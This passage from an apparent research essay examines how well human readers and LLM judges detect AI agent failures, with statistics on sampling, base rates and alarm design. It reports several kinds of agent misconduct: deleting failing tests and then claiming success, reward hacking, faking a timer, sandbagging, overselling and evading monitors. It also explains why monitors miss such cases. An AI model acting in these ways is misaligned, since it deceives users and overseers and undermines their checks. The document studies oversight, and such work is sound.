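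4. Where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring points, they tried points in between to narrow the fall down to one step. They then made 32 attempts on each side of the largest fall.
5. They looked for a *point of no return*, the earliest step from which they could say with 95% confidence that the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%.

Shen and colleagues call the chance of success from a given point its *prefix value*, V. The loss at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t). In a failed run, these losses add up to the agent's initial chance of success, so the method can divide the blame among several steps.

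In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Of 32 attempts continued from step 5, 9 succeeded. At step 6, the agent decided the bug must lie in a different part of the code and ran a harmless file search there. None of the 32 attempts continued from that point succeeded. Three of the four main LLM judges blamed step 17, where the agent first spelled out its wrong diagnosis. A human annotator chose step 20, and the fourth judge chose step 49.

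### How the human and the judges compared

The four main judges, all OpenAI models, read the 47 failed runs and 10 successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 and one person with a software-engineering background read 30 of the failed runs and the same 10 successful ones, shown as plain pages in random order. No reader knew the outcomes, and all used Rahman and colleagues' definition of a first mistake. The last column shows how many of each reader's marked steps fell where the re-runs showed the largest loss.

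| Reader | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs with no mistake found | Marks at the largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 | 3 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 | 3 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 10 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 36 |
| OpenAI o3 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 47 | 0 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 10 | 11 of 30 | 1 of 19 |
| Human annotator | 1 of 10 | 7 of 30 | 2 of 23 |

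The two GPT-6 judges missed almost no failed runs, but they also flagged most of the successful ones. Some of those flags may point to real errors that the agent later corrected, but the definition counts only errors that contribute to a wrong outcome. The human flagged far fewer successful runs but found nothing wrong in 23% of the failed ones. Another AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, flagged no successful runs. These false-positive rates are very uncertain because there were only ten successful runs. One flag in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

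GPT-6 Astra raised more false alarms than o3, even though it gave the same answer three times in a row on 19 of 20 transcripts and o3 did so on only 5. Pooling the two GPT-6 judges' answers would not reduce errors much, because they gave identical answers on 52 of 57 runs and so share most of their mistakes.

Neither the human nor the AI judges were good at finding where the run was lost. Shen and colleagues found that 16% of the agent's total loss fell within one step of the GPT-6 judges' marks, compared with 14% for the human, 5% for o3 and 4% for a step chosen at random. The four main judges marked 95 different steps between them, and the agent's measured chance of success didn't fall at 64 of those. It also didn't fall at 5 of the 10 human marks that the researchers could test. Readers tended to mark where a wrong idea became visible, often in an edit to the code, but the agent had usually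 adopted the idea earlier, while it was still exploring.

The measured points were also more useful for deciding when to restart the agent. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting where a fresh attempt was more likely to succeed than continuing would raise the agent's success rate from 44% to 57%. They estimated that restarting wherever a judge saw a mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because this would interrupt runs that were going to succeed. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

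The re-runs are also an imperfect reference. In 30 of the 47 failures, the agent's chance of success fell gradually over many steps, so no single step was decisive. In simulations based on the measured data, the full procedure recovered its own decisive step exactly only 28% of the time. The tests of individual marks mostly used 16 attempts on each side, which is too few to rule out a small loss. So the readers' very low scores for identifying the exact step are partly due to a badly posed question, but this doesn't explain their false alarms.

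The method also doesn't measure misconduct. Suppose the discount agent misunderstands the discount rules at step 4 and deletes the failing test at step 30. Re-runs might show that it had no chance of fixing the bug after step 4, but an overseer would still want to know that it deleted the test.

### When human labels are the answer key

A test that scores AI judges against human labels treats the annotators' mistakes as correct answers. If annotators label 90 of 100 runs correctly, a perfect judge would score 90%, while a judge that copied every label, including the ten wrong ones, would score 100%. The test can therefore show how well a judge imitates people, but not whether it reads transcripts better than they do. For the same reason, Scout's high scores may mean that it has learned to find agents' mistakes, or that it has learned the annotators' habits.

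In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the raw transcripts in Who&When and found that 26 of the 58 runs by the hand-designed team had crashed after the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed the coordinating agent in 4 of the 25 runs and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, in the other 21. The agents may well have made mistakes before the crash, but the labels have no category for crashes, so a judge that reported one would get no credit.

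Wang and colleagues also had Claude trace 88 of the failures back to their origin. It chose the same step as the human label in 40 runs and an earlier one in 37. Some of the difference arises because an error's origin is not quite the same as the decisive error. Nobody has yet checked Claude's choices against a fresh human reading, so it is unclear whether Claude or the human labelers were right.

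Using more annotators helps, but comparing a judge with their majority vote can mislead. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts had a kappa of only 0.40 with one another on one question, while an LLM judge had a kappa of 0.71 with their majority vote. This doesn't show that the judge outperformed the experts, because a majority vote cancels out individual quirks, much as averaging did for Goldberg's psychologists, and is therefore easier to agree with than any single expert. A fair test would also compare each expert with the majority of the others. Sometimes there may be no single right answer to vote on. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the failing step as partly a matter of perspective and scores a judge on how it ranks several candidate steps.

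Another approach is to plant the errors. Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 failed runs. Its creators made each one by inserting an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so the location of the error is certain. But planted errors may differ from natural ones, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* warns that superficial clues can reveal them.

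Some failures can be confirmed without reading the transcript. Comparing the test files before and after a run would show whether the discount agent deleted a test, even if the overseers and the LLM judge both got it wrong. Where no such check exists, a team can at least give the runs on which people and the judge disagree to a new reader who doesn't know who assigned which label.

### What reading costs

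The three Who&When experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labeling failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They often had to open the web pages an agent had visited to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

Shen and colleagues paid $53 for all the readings by their four main judges and a smaller fifth one, including repeats, or roughly 10 cents a reading. Re-running the agent cost far more because each failure took an average of 331 restarts. Re-running is therefore practical for testing readers on a few dozen runs, but it can't replace reading.

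At these rates, the team that reads 100 of the discount agent's runs a day would need about 46 hours to read them, or six full-time readers. An LLM judge could read all 10,000 for about $1,000. Looking for a deleted test should take a person much less than 27 minutes, since it doesn't require working out why the run failed. But even at 5 minutes a run, reading all 10,000 would take more than 800 hours a day.

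## How many runs does it take to see a pattern?

A team that can read only 100 of the discount agent's 10,000 daily runs may go days without seeing a deleted test, however carefully it reads. The wait depends mostly on how often the agent deletes tests.

### Seeing a failure at least once

If a failure occurs in a share p of all runs, a randomly chosen run is free of it with probability 1 − p, and n such runs are all free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

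chance of at least one sighting = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The discount agent deletes a test in 0.5% of runs, so the team has a 39% chance of seeing at least one deletion in its first 100 runs. The chance passes 50% at 139 runs and 95% at 598, which take six days to read.

One deletion may look like an accident, so suppose the team needs to see three before it suspects a pattern. The chance of seeing at least three reaches 95% after about 1,260 runs, or nearly 13 days. On average, the third sighting comes sooner, after 600 runs.

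| Base rate | Runs for a 95% chance of one sighting | Runs for a 95% chance of three | Days of reading for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 30 | less than half |
| 5% | 59 | 124 | just over 1 |
| 0.5% | 598 | about 1,260 | nearly 13 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 6,300 | 63 |

These figures hold only if readers recognise every failure they see. Otherwise, p in the formula becomes p times the fraction they recognise. If readers missed deleted tests as often as Shen and colleagues' annotator missed failed runs (7 times in 30), they would need about 1,640 runs for three sightings. If they missed half, they would need about 2,500, or 25 days. Even these estimates are optimistic if the misses aren't random, because reading more runs doesn't help when a failure takes a form that no reader recognises.

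Readers also have to pool their sightings. If six full-time readers share the 100 daily runs, each reads about 17 a day. A reader who never talked to the others would need about 75 days to be reasonably sure of seeing three deletions.

Reading the runs most likely to contain the failure can save much of this time. If deleted tests were ten times as common among runs that finished in suspiciously few steps as among all runs, the team could read 124 of those instead of 1,260 random ones. But it would no longer know how common the failure is overall.

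The detector in the example scans everything and catches 80% of the deletions. It has a 95% chance of flagging three of them within about 1,570 runs, which the agent completes in less than four hours. To benefit from that head start, someone still has to pick out the three correct flags from the false alarms.

### Seeing none at all

A team that has read 300 runs without finding a deleted test can be 95% confident that the agent deletes tests in at most about 1% of runs. This limit comes from the same formula. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the *rule of three*: if something has not happened in n cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n.

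Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting operations without complications. It works well for samples larger than about 30. After 300 clean runs, the team's failure rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 deleted tests a day.

An upper limit that looks tiny can still matter. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, considers a test that gave no false positives in 13,000 cases. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3 in 13,000. At that rate, a positive result in the paper's example would be right only 1.7% of the time.

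The rule uses only the number of clean runs, but a team often knows more. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such knowledge in the estimate, and warns that a cautious upper limit can backfire when people use it in later decisions. Suppose the previous version of the agent deleted tests in 0.5% of runs and the developer claims to have fixed this. If the fix did nothing, the team would still have a 22% chance of seeing 300 clean runs in a row, so a team with good reason to doubt the fix should remain doubtful after such a result.

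### Noticing that a rate has changed

Subtle changes take far longer to see. Suppose an agent has been deleting tests in 1% of its runs, and an update to the underlying model raises this to 1.5%. On 10,000 runs a day that means 50 more customers with an untested fix, every day. To detect the change, a team compares the rate before the update with the rate after it. The number of runs needed on each side is approximately:

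n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The terms p(1 − p) measure how much the counts vary by chance.

For 1% and 1.5%, n is about 7,700. It is this large mostly because the formula divides by the squared difference between the two, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the runs.

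| Change in rate | Runs needed on each side | Days of reading after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 1.5% | about 7,700 | 77 |
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 | 23 |
| 1% to 5% | about 280 | 3 |
| 1% to 20% | about 40 | less than half |

The agent produces 7,700 runs in less than a day, so a perfect detector could find the smallest of these changes by the next day. The readers would need 77 days, and by then the developer might well have replaced the model again. The imperfect detector in the running example would take about three days because its false alarms dilute the change. The share of runs it flags would rise only from 2.8% to 3.2%.

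### A running alarm

The calculation above assumes that the team knows when the change may have happened and tests for it once. Usually the team doesn't know and has to keep watching. If it repeated the test every day, it would get a "significant" result about every 20 days even when nothing had changed.

CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a method for continuous monitoring that the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. The same agent completes 2,500 runs in six hours. Assuming for simplicity that the detector counts correctly, it should find about 25 deletions in those runs at the old rate and 37 or 38 at the new one.

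1. The team picks a reference value between the two expected counts, here 31.
2. Every six hours, it subtracts 31 from the number of deletions and adds the result to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, the team sets it back to zero. Otherwise a long quiet spell would build up a deficit that could hide a later rise.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, here 15, the alarm goes off.

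In this invented sequence, the update arrives at the start of the fifth period.

| Period | Deletions | Minus 31 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 28 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 33 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 21 | −10 | 0 |
| 5 | 36 | +5 | 5 |
| 6 | 35 | +4 | 9 |
| 7 | 38 | +7 | 16: alarm |

The count of 33 in period 3 is nearly as high as the 35 in period 6, but a low count follows it and the running total returns to zero. After the update, the small excesses add up. With these settings, false alarms should occur less than once a year on average, and a real rise to 1.5% should set off the alarm after about 18 hours. A higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but delay the detection of real rises.

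Readers could keep the same tally by hand, but each row would take them 25 days. Someone must also decide what to count before a person or a machine can start the tally.

### What people conclude from a few cases

People who read transcripts rarely do such calculations. They form an impression from the few cases they have seen, and psychologists have found several ways these impressions go wrong.

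People can put too much faith in small samples. Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, gave a questionnaire to psychologists with statistical training at two professional meetings. It described an experiment on 20 people that had confirmed a theory with a statistically significant result, and asked how likely a repetition with 10 more people was to be significant too. The median answer was 85%. If the true effect is exactly as large as the first experiment suggested, the correct answer is a little under 50%, because chance affects a smaller sample much more.

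By the law of large numbers, large samples tend to resemble the population they come from, but people expect small ones to do the same. A reader who finds three deleted tests in 20 runs may report that the agent deletes tests 15% of the time, when the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) confirmed this effect in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, using coin flips and real payments. They also found that people underestimated how reliable large samples are, so a reader who trusts a handful of runs too much may still give too little weight to a dashboard that summarizes many.

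Another error is to see connections that aren't there. Loren and Jean Chapman studied a test in which patients draw a person and a psychologist interprets the drawing. Clinicians agreed on what to look for, and 91% thought unusual eyes were a sign of a suspicious patient, as Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld recount in *Illusory Correlation* (2015). Earlier research had shown that such signs didn't work. The Chapmans then showed students drawings paired at random with statements about the patient's symptoms. The students reported finding the same signs the clinicians believed in.

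In *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, King and Koehler (2000) gave 78 students a book of 40 handwriting samples, each next to a made-up personality profile, and 15 minutes to look for connections. The pairing was random, but the students reported the links that handwriting analysts claim, for example between large writing and a large ego. Half the students had a version of the book with every personality score reversed. The two groups' average ratings still correlated at 0.83, though the groups should have disagreed or seen nothing if they had been responding to the data. The similarity in meaning between the words for the handwriting and the trait predicted the ratings.

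Looking longer or more often doesn't reliably stop people from seeing false patterns. The Chapmans' effect was just as strong when students went through the drawings on three separate days, or took as long as they liked. Training may not help either. Watts and colleagues describe a study of a personality questionnaire in which graduate students who had taken a course on it saw false links for nine of ten behaviours, while undergraduates saw them for six.

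The usual explanation is that people remember the cases where both things happened and neglect the rest. Suppose an overseer suspects that the agent deletes tests when the customer says the fix is urgent. Here are 1,000 invented runs:

| | Deleted a test | Did not | Share that deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent request | 12 | 588 | 2% |
| Ordinary request | 8 | 392 | 2% |

Urgency made no difference to how often deletions happened. Of the 20 deletions, 12 followed an urgent request, but most requests were urgent anyway. An overseer who suspects urgency and thinks back over the deletions will still feel confirmed, because correcting the mistake takes the 980 uneventful runs, which nobody remembers. An LLM judge asked to guess what triggers a failure could make the same mistake, since it too has learned which words go together. Software would avoid it by counting the runs with and without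 a deletion, for both urgent and non-urgent requests.

### Reacting to change

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested whether people notice a change soon enough. A computer drew balls from a mostly red urn and could switch once, without notice, to a mostly blue one. Participants knew how different the urns were and the chance of a switch before each draw. In the first of three studies, 40 people watched sequences of ten balls and estimated after each ball how likely it was that the switch had happened.

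If the first ball is blue, the probability that a switch has happened depends on the mix of balls in each urn and the chance of a switch. If the urns are 60% and 40% red and the chance of a switch is 2%, the probability is only 3%. If the urns are 90% and 10% red and the chance of a switch is 20%, it is 69%. People adjusted for such differences, but much too little. They reacted mainly to the colour of the ball and neglected the system that produced it.

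The clearest numbers come from the third study, in which 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball for money. In the stable setting with similar urns, they first bet on blue when the true probability of a switch averaged 11%, but in the changeable setting with very different urns, they waited until it was 90%. Overall, they changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. In the first study, people reacted too slowly in 11 of the 12 settings, though the gap was again largest where change was likely and the evidence clear. The bias weakened after the first few rounds and then persisted, even though participants in the first study learned after each round when the switch had occurred.

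*Demand Forecasting Behavior* reports the same pattern among people forecasting sales from past figures. Reading transcripts is messier than either task, so applying these results to overseers is an extrapolation. Still, an overseer's ordinary week closely resembles the stable setting with similar urns. The agent is the same as yesterday, and one bad run is weak evidence that it has become worse. People in that position will tend to raise the alarm too early. They tend to react too slowly just after a developer has replaced the model, when a change is likely and an unmistakable new failure is strong evidence of one.

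### Can a small sample be an advantage?

The psychologist Yaakov Kareev has argued that small samples can help people notice correlations. When two things are correlated, a small sample will usually make the correlation look stronger than it is, so someone who has seen only a few cases may notice it sooner. *Through a Narrow Window* (Kareev, Lieberman and Lev, 1997) reports experiments with 112 and 144 participants, in which people who saw smaller samples, or who could hold less in memory, perceived the correlation as stronger and predicted more accurately. *Seven (indeed, plus or minus two) and the detection of correlations* (2000) calculates that for strong correlations, above 0.5, the samples most likely to exaggerate the correlation have about seven items, which is also about as many as people can keep in mind at once.

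If this is right, it favours human overseers, who work from a few remembered cases. But a sample that exaggerates real correlations will also show some that don't exist. Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson objected in 2005 that Kareev had analysed only situations in which a correlation existed, and so had left out the false alarms.

Anderson and Doherty (2003), in *A Criterion-Specific Advantage for Small Samples in the Detection of Correlation*, had already taken false alarms into account. They simulated samples of 5 and 10 from two populations, one with a correlation of 0.56 and one with none. They declared a correlation whenever the correlation in the sample exceeded a cut-off, and scored each sample size by the share of real correlations detected minus the share of false alarms. Samples of 5 scored better with a cut-off of 0.8 or 0.9, and samples of 10 scored better with 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7.

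This happens because larger samples settle near the true value of 0.56 and so rarely pass a cut-off of 0.8, while small samples vary enough to pass it occasionally. Someone with more data could lower the cut-off. *Decision Quality (Always) Increases With the Size of Information Samples* (2010) makes this point against a later version of the argument: a small sample does better only if the decision rule fails to use the extra information in a large one.

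In *And yet the small-sample effect does hold* (2005), Kareev replies that the original analysis stands once one weighs the gains and losses from every outcome, and that the critics had blurred the difference between weak and strong correlations. The point about gains and losses has some merit. If missing a pattern does serious harm and checking a false lead takes ten minutes, jumping to conclusions is a reasonable way to generate leads.

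The experimental evidence has held up less well. *Small samples do not cause greater accuracy* (Evans and Buehner, 2011) re-examined experiments in which people chose when to stop looking. It suggests that people who happened to get clear data early stopped early, so small samples accompanied good answers without causing them. *Simple predictions fueled by capacity limitations* (Gaissmaier, Schooler and Rieskamp, 2006) found that people with less memory capacity did better until the environment changed, and then people with more did better. Both effects appeared only in men. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) found that illusory correlations grow stronger as memory capacity shrinks, as one would expect if small samples exaggerate correlations whether or not they are real.

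I think the critics have the stronger argument. A small sample contains less information, and at most it can push a hesitant person to act earlier on a strong pattern. A table of counts may do that more safely. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* (Zhang and Dai, 2023) compared 27 students who looked at cases one by one until they felt ready to judge a correlation with 27 others who saw the same cases as a table. The students with the table judged the real correlations to be stronger.

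### When a few cases are enough

A few cases are enough to show that a failure happens when it was thought to be almost impossible. If an agent deleted tests in at most one run in 10,000, as its team believed, the chance of seeing at least three deletions in 100 random runs would be about one in six million. After three such cases, the team can stop counting and look for the cause, provided the deletions are unmistakable.

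Now suppose the team already knows that the agent deletes tests in 1% of runs, and wonders whether an update has raised this to 1.5%. With 100 runs a day, three or more deletions would occur on 8% of days at the old rate and on 19% at the new one. The same three transcripts are now only weak evidence that the rate has risen, even though they are just as striking to read.

A few cases can't show how common a failure is or what triggers it. Three deletions in 600 runs are consistent with any rate from about 0.1% to 1.5%, or between 10 and 150 deletions a day at 10,000 runs a day. To check a suspected trigger, a team also needs to look at runs where the failure didn't happen, unless it can test the trigger directly, as ProbeAgent does.

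## What changes when the failure is rare?

When a failure is rare, even a good detector can make more mistakes than someone who never reports anything. Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen made this point about psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955). They argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than always giving the most common diagnosis.

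The detector in the running example doesn't meet this standard. On an average day, the discount agent deletes a test in 50 of its 10,000 runs. The detector catches 40 of these deletions and misses 10. It also flags 199 of the 9,950 sound runs, so it makes 209 mistakes in all, compared with 50 if it declared every run sound.

The detector can still be worth running, because a missed deletion may leave a customer with a broken shop, while a false alarm takes a few minutes to read. It is worth running if a missed deletion is at least five times as bad as a false alarm. But if the agent deleted a test in only one run in 10,000, a missed deletion would have to be about 250 times as bad as a false alarm.

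### Most alerts are wrong

The share of alerts that are correct depends on three numbers:

precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the base rate, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. The table shows the formula's results for 10,000 runs, with the detector's sensitivity fixed at 80% and its false-positive rate at 2%.

| Base rate | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
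|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 160 | 91% |
| 5% | 400 | 190 | 68% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 199 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 200 | 0.4% |

The detector is the same in every row. At a base rate of 20%, the team would probably be delighted with it, but at 0.01% they would find only one deleted test for every 250 alerts they checked. To reach 50% precision at that rate, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.008%. By the rule of three, the team could be confident of this only after the detector had scanned about 37,500 sound runs without a false alarm.

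Even experts tend to overlook the base rate. Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues treated a sign's sensitivity as if it were its precision, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false-positive rate of 5%, then asked 60 doctors and medical students how likely it was that someone who tested positive was ill. Almost half answered 95%. Only 11 gave the right answer, which is about 2% if the test catches every case.

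### A rise in the number of alerts

A team looking for a pattern only needs to notice that something has changed, and the number of alerts can show this even when most of them are wrong.

Before the discount agent starts deleting tests, the detector raises about 200 false alerts a day. This number varies by chance from day to day, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14. Once the agent deletes a test in 0.5% of runs, the average rises to 239. That increase of 39 is about 2.8 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a count that high on fewer than one day in 200. A reviewer who opens 20 of the alerts should find three or four deleted tests, whereas 20 random runs would probably contain none.

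At one deletion in 10,000 runs, the average rises by less than one alert a day, which nobody could see against a standard deviation of 14. The increase is 50 times smaller than in the first case, so someone would have to add up the counts over 50², or 2,500, days (nearly seven years) for it to stand out as clearly as it did in one day in the first case.

This argument depends on the false-positive rate staying at 2%. If it drifts up to 2.4%, the detector raises 240 alerts a day even if the agent deletes no tests. Ordinary events could cause this drift, such as the company winning customers with different kinds of shop, the developer replacing the model inside the agent, or someone rewording the judge's instructions.

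### Cheating and honest failure

Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, measured how much the wording of the instructions can matter. In the test, an agent checks delivery records for a list of orders, and its visible score is the share of orders it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. Unnoticed mistakes in orders it marks complete can also inflate the score without any cheating. A separate program replayed every run to determine which of these had happened.

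Three LLM judges then read the same 60 runs by a small Llama agent. The table shows results for two of the judges and for a check with two fixed rules, one for each way of cheating. One prompt listed the two forbidden actions, and the other defined cheating by its effect on the score.

| Judge | Cheating attempts flagged | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompt listing actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 |
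| Llama 8B, prompt about effects | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, prompt about effects | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |

Changing the prompt made the Llama judge flag more than half of honest failures, up from none. A team that made such a change without recording it would see alerts rise sharply and might conclude that the agent had started cheating.

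An agent that becomes less competent can also set off more alerts. In another of Kezendirane's studies, with 288 completed runs by a smaller agent, the Llama judge with the same prompt flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes. At those rates, if honest failures rose from 20% to 40% of 10,000 daily runs, with no cheating, the judge would raise about 260 extra alerts a day, compared with the 39 that the deleted tests add in the running example.

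Nine of the Gemini judge's ten flags were right, which looks much better, but the agent had tried to cheat in about a quarter of the runs. If it had tried in only 0.5% of them, about one flag in eight would be right, assuming the same sensitivity and false-positive rate. This estimate is rough because one false alarm among 44 sound runs is too few to measure the false-positive rate well.

Fixed rules did best here, as Meehl would have expected, because the designer already knew the two ways of cheating. But they flagged none of 25 runs that used a trick neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned, which was to add extra orders to the list and complete those. Gemini also flagged none, although it usually described the extra orders correctly. The Llama judge, given the full record of actions, flagged all 25, but every one of its explanations described something that hadn't happened.

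### How many alerts can a team check?

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 transcripts for testing such judges, of which people reviewed 2,690. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly).

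The judges' precision would depend on how common the failure was where a team used them. At the 0.7% base rate that METR found for o3 on its large collection of tasks, only about one flag in nine would be right. A company with 10,000 runs a day would have to check more than 500 alerts daily.

The judges also missed some blatant cases. One agent was supposed to make a program run faster, but instead changed the clock so that time seemed to pass a thousand times more slowly. The judge, o4-mini, gave this run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent hadn't tampered with any timers. The sandbagging result may be too optimistic. METR found no severe natural examples, so it told a model to underperform and then edited the instruction out of the model's written reasoning. The sandbagging is often obvious in the resulting transcripts.

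Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with newer judges, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Newer models are therefore better at catching reward hacking, but higher sensitivity barely improves precision when the failure is rare. At o3's base rate, even a judge that caught every case would be wrong in seven of every eight flags.

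### Estimating the rate

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI judges are poorly suited to catching every case but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate requires a correction, since the raw share of flagged runs includes the false alarms:

estimated base rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

In the running example, the detector flags 2.39% of runs. Subtracting the 2% false-positive rate leaves 0.39%, and dividing that by 78% gives the correct base rate of 0.5%, even though five of every six alerts were wrong.

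But the team has to know the false-positive rate precisely. If it believed the rate was 1.9%, it would estimate a base rate of 0.63%, which is probably close enough. If the true base rate were 0.01%, the same small error would produce an estimate of 0.14%, about 14 times too high. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds for fairly common failures but is doubtful for very rare ones.

Transluce's analysis of real coding sessions shows how hard it is to meet this requirement. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) searched 8,600 sessions for *overselling*, which means giving the user a misleadingly good picture of the work, and *monitor evasion*, which means weakening a check on the work without permission. Of the sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset, 1.8% contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion. A case counted as severe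 if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

One of these sessions closely resembles the discount example. An agent updating a set of tests couldn't get one to pass. It deleted that test, mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests.

The judge was Claude Opus 5, working from long rubrics. According to *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the team tried the rubrics on 100 random sessions, checked some of the cases the judge called severe, and compared its verdicts with hand labels on a small set of transcripts. The team then had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue as strongly as possible that each severe behaviour had not occurred and decide whether to overturn the verdict. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics.

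These checks should have removed many false alarms, but they don't provide a false-positive rate. A hundred random sessions would contain about two severe cases of each kind, too few to measure sensitivity. Even if the judge had raised no false alarms on the other sessions, the false-positive rate could still be up to about 3% by the rule of three, which is higher than the rate of severe cases the team was trying to measure.

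Transluce's own coding sessions provide better evidence. The judge flagged severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions and severe overselling in 0.1% of 3,627. If it wrongly flagged 2% of sound sessions, it would have flagged about 70 in each group. So false alarms probably don't explain most of the SWE-chat cases, unless something makes them more likely in those sessions, such as more review rules that an agent could appear to break.

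The sensitivity is more doubtful. The team found it hard to catch agents that misled by omission, since this requires checking the whole transcript for what they left out. The team also told the judge to call a case severe only on strong evidence. The true rates may therefore be higher than 2%.

One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's sessions had unusually explicit rules about code review. Such clustering also makes the figure of 2.8 standard deviations less reliable, because the calculation treats every run as independent. A single customer with 40 similar runs could raise the daily count from 200 to 240. Counting the customers with at least one alert, as well as the total alerts, would make this easier to spot.

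### People miss rare things

People have a different problem with rarity. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of them. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something.

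Some of the misses may be hasty key presses. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and the effect almost disappeared. But in 2009 Michael Van Wert, Todd Horowitz and Wolfe found that people still missed many rare targets in harder searches that resembled baggage X-rays, even when they could correct themselves.

The effect also occurs among experts doing their normal work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of a breast screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but 12% when reading the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer.

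Reading a transcript differs from searching a picture, and a deleted test may be easier to recognise than a faint tumour. But the overseers of the discount agent work under the conditions that produce the effect, since 199 of every 200 runs they read contain no deleted test. Missing 30% of the deletions would lengthen their wait for three sightings from nearly 13 days to about 18.

Rarity therefore worsens human and automated detection in different ways. A detector with a fixed threshold catches the same share of deletions when they are rare, but most of its alerts are false. As deletions become rarer, a person raises fewer false alarms but misses a larger share of the real cases. Demanding stronger evidence for an unlikely event is sensible if misses and false alarms do equal harm, but it is a poor policy if a miss does far more.

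A detector can reduce the low-prevalence effect for the people who check its alerts. At a precision of 17%, about one alert in six is real, so reviewers see deleted tests often enough to keep looking for them. At 0.4%, only one alert in 250 is real, so checking alerts is as monotonous as checking random runs, and a tired reviewer may dismiss a real one.

### Long shifts and long transcripts

Attention also declines over time. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because radar operators were missing submarines late in their watches. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in small steps and reporting its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the second. An overseer might therefore be most attentive in the first half hour of the day, although reading is less monotonous than watching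 a pointer.

Frequent false alarms can have the same result. Voss, a blogger, reports that 85% to 99% of hospital monitor alarms are false or require no action, and that nurses stop responding to them. In the running example, 83% of the alerts are false, just below that range.

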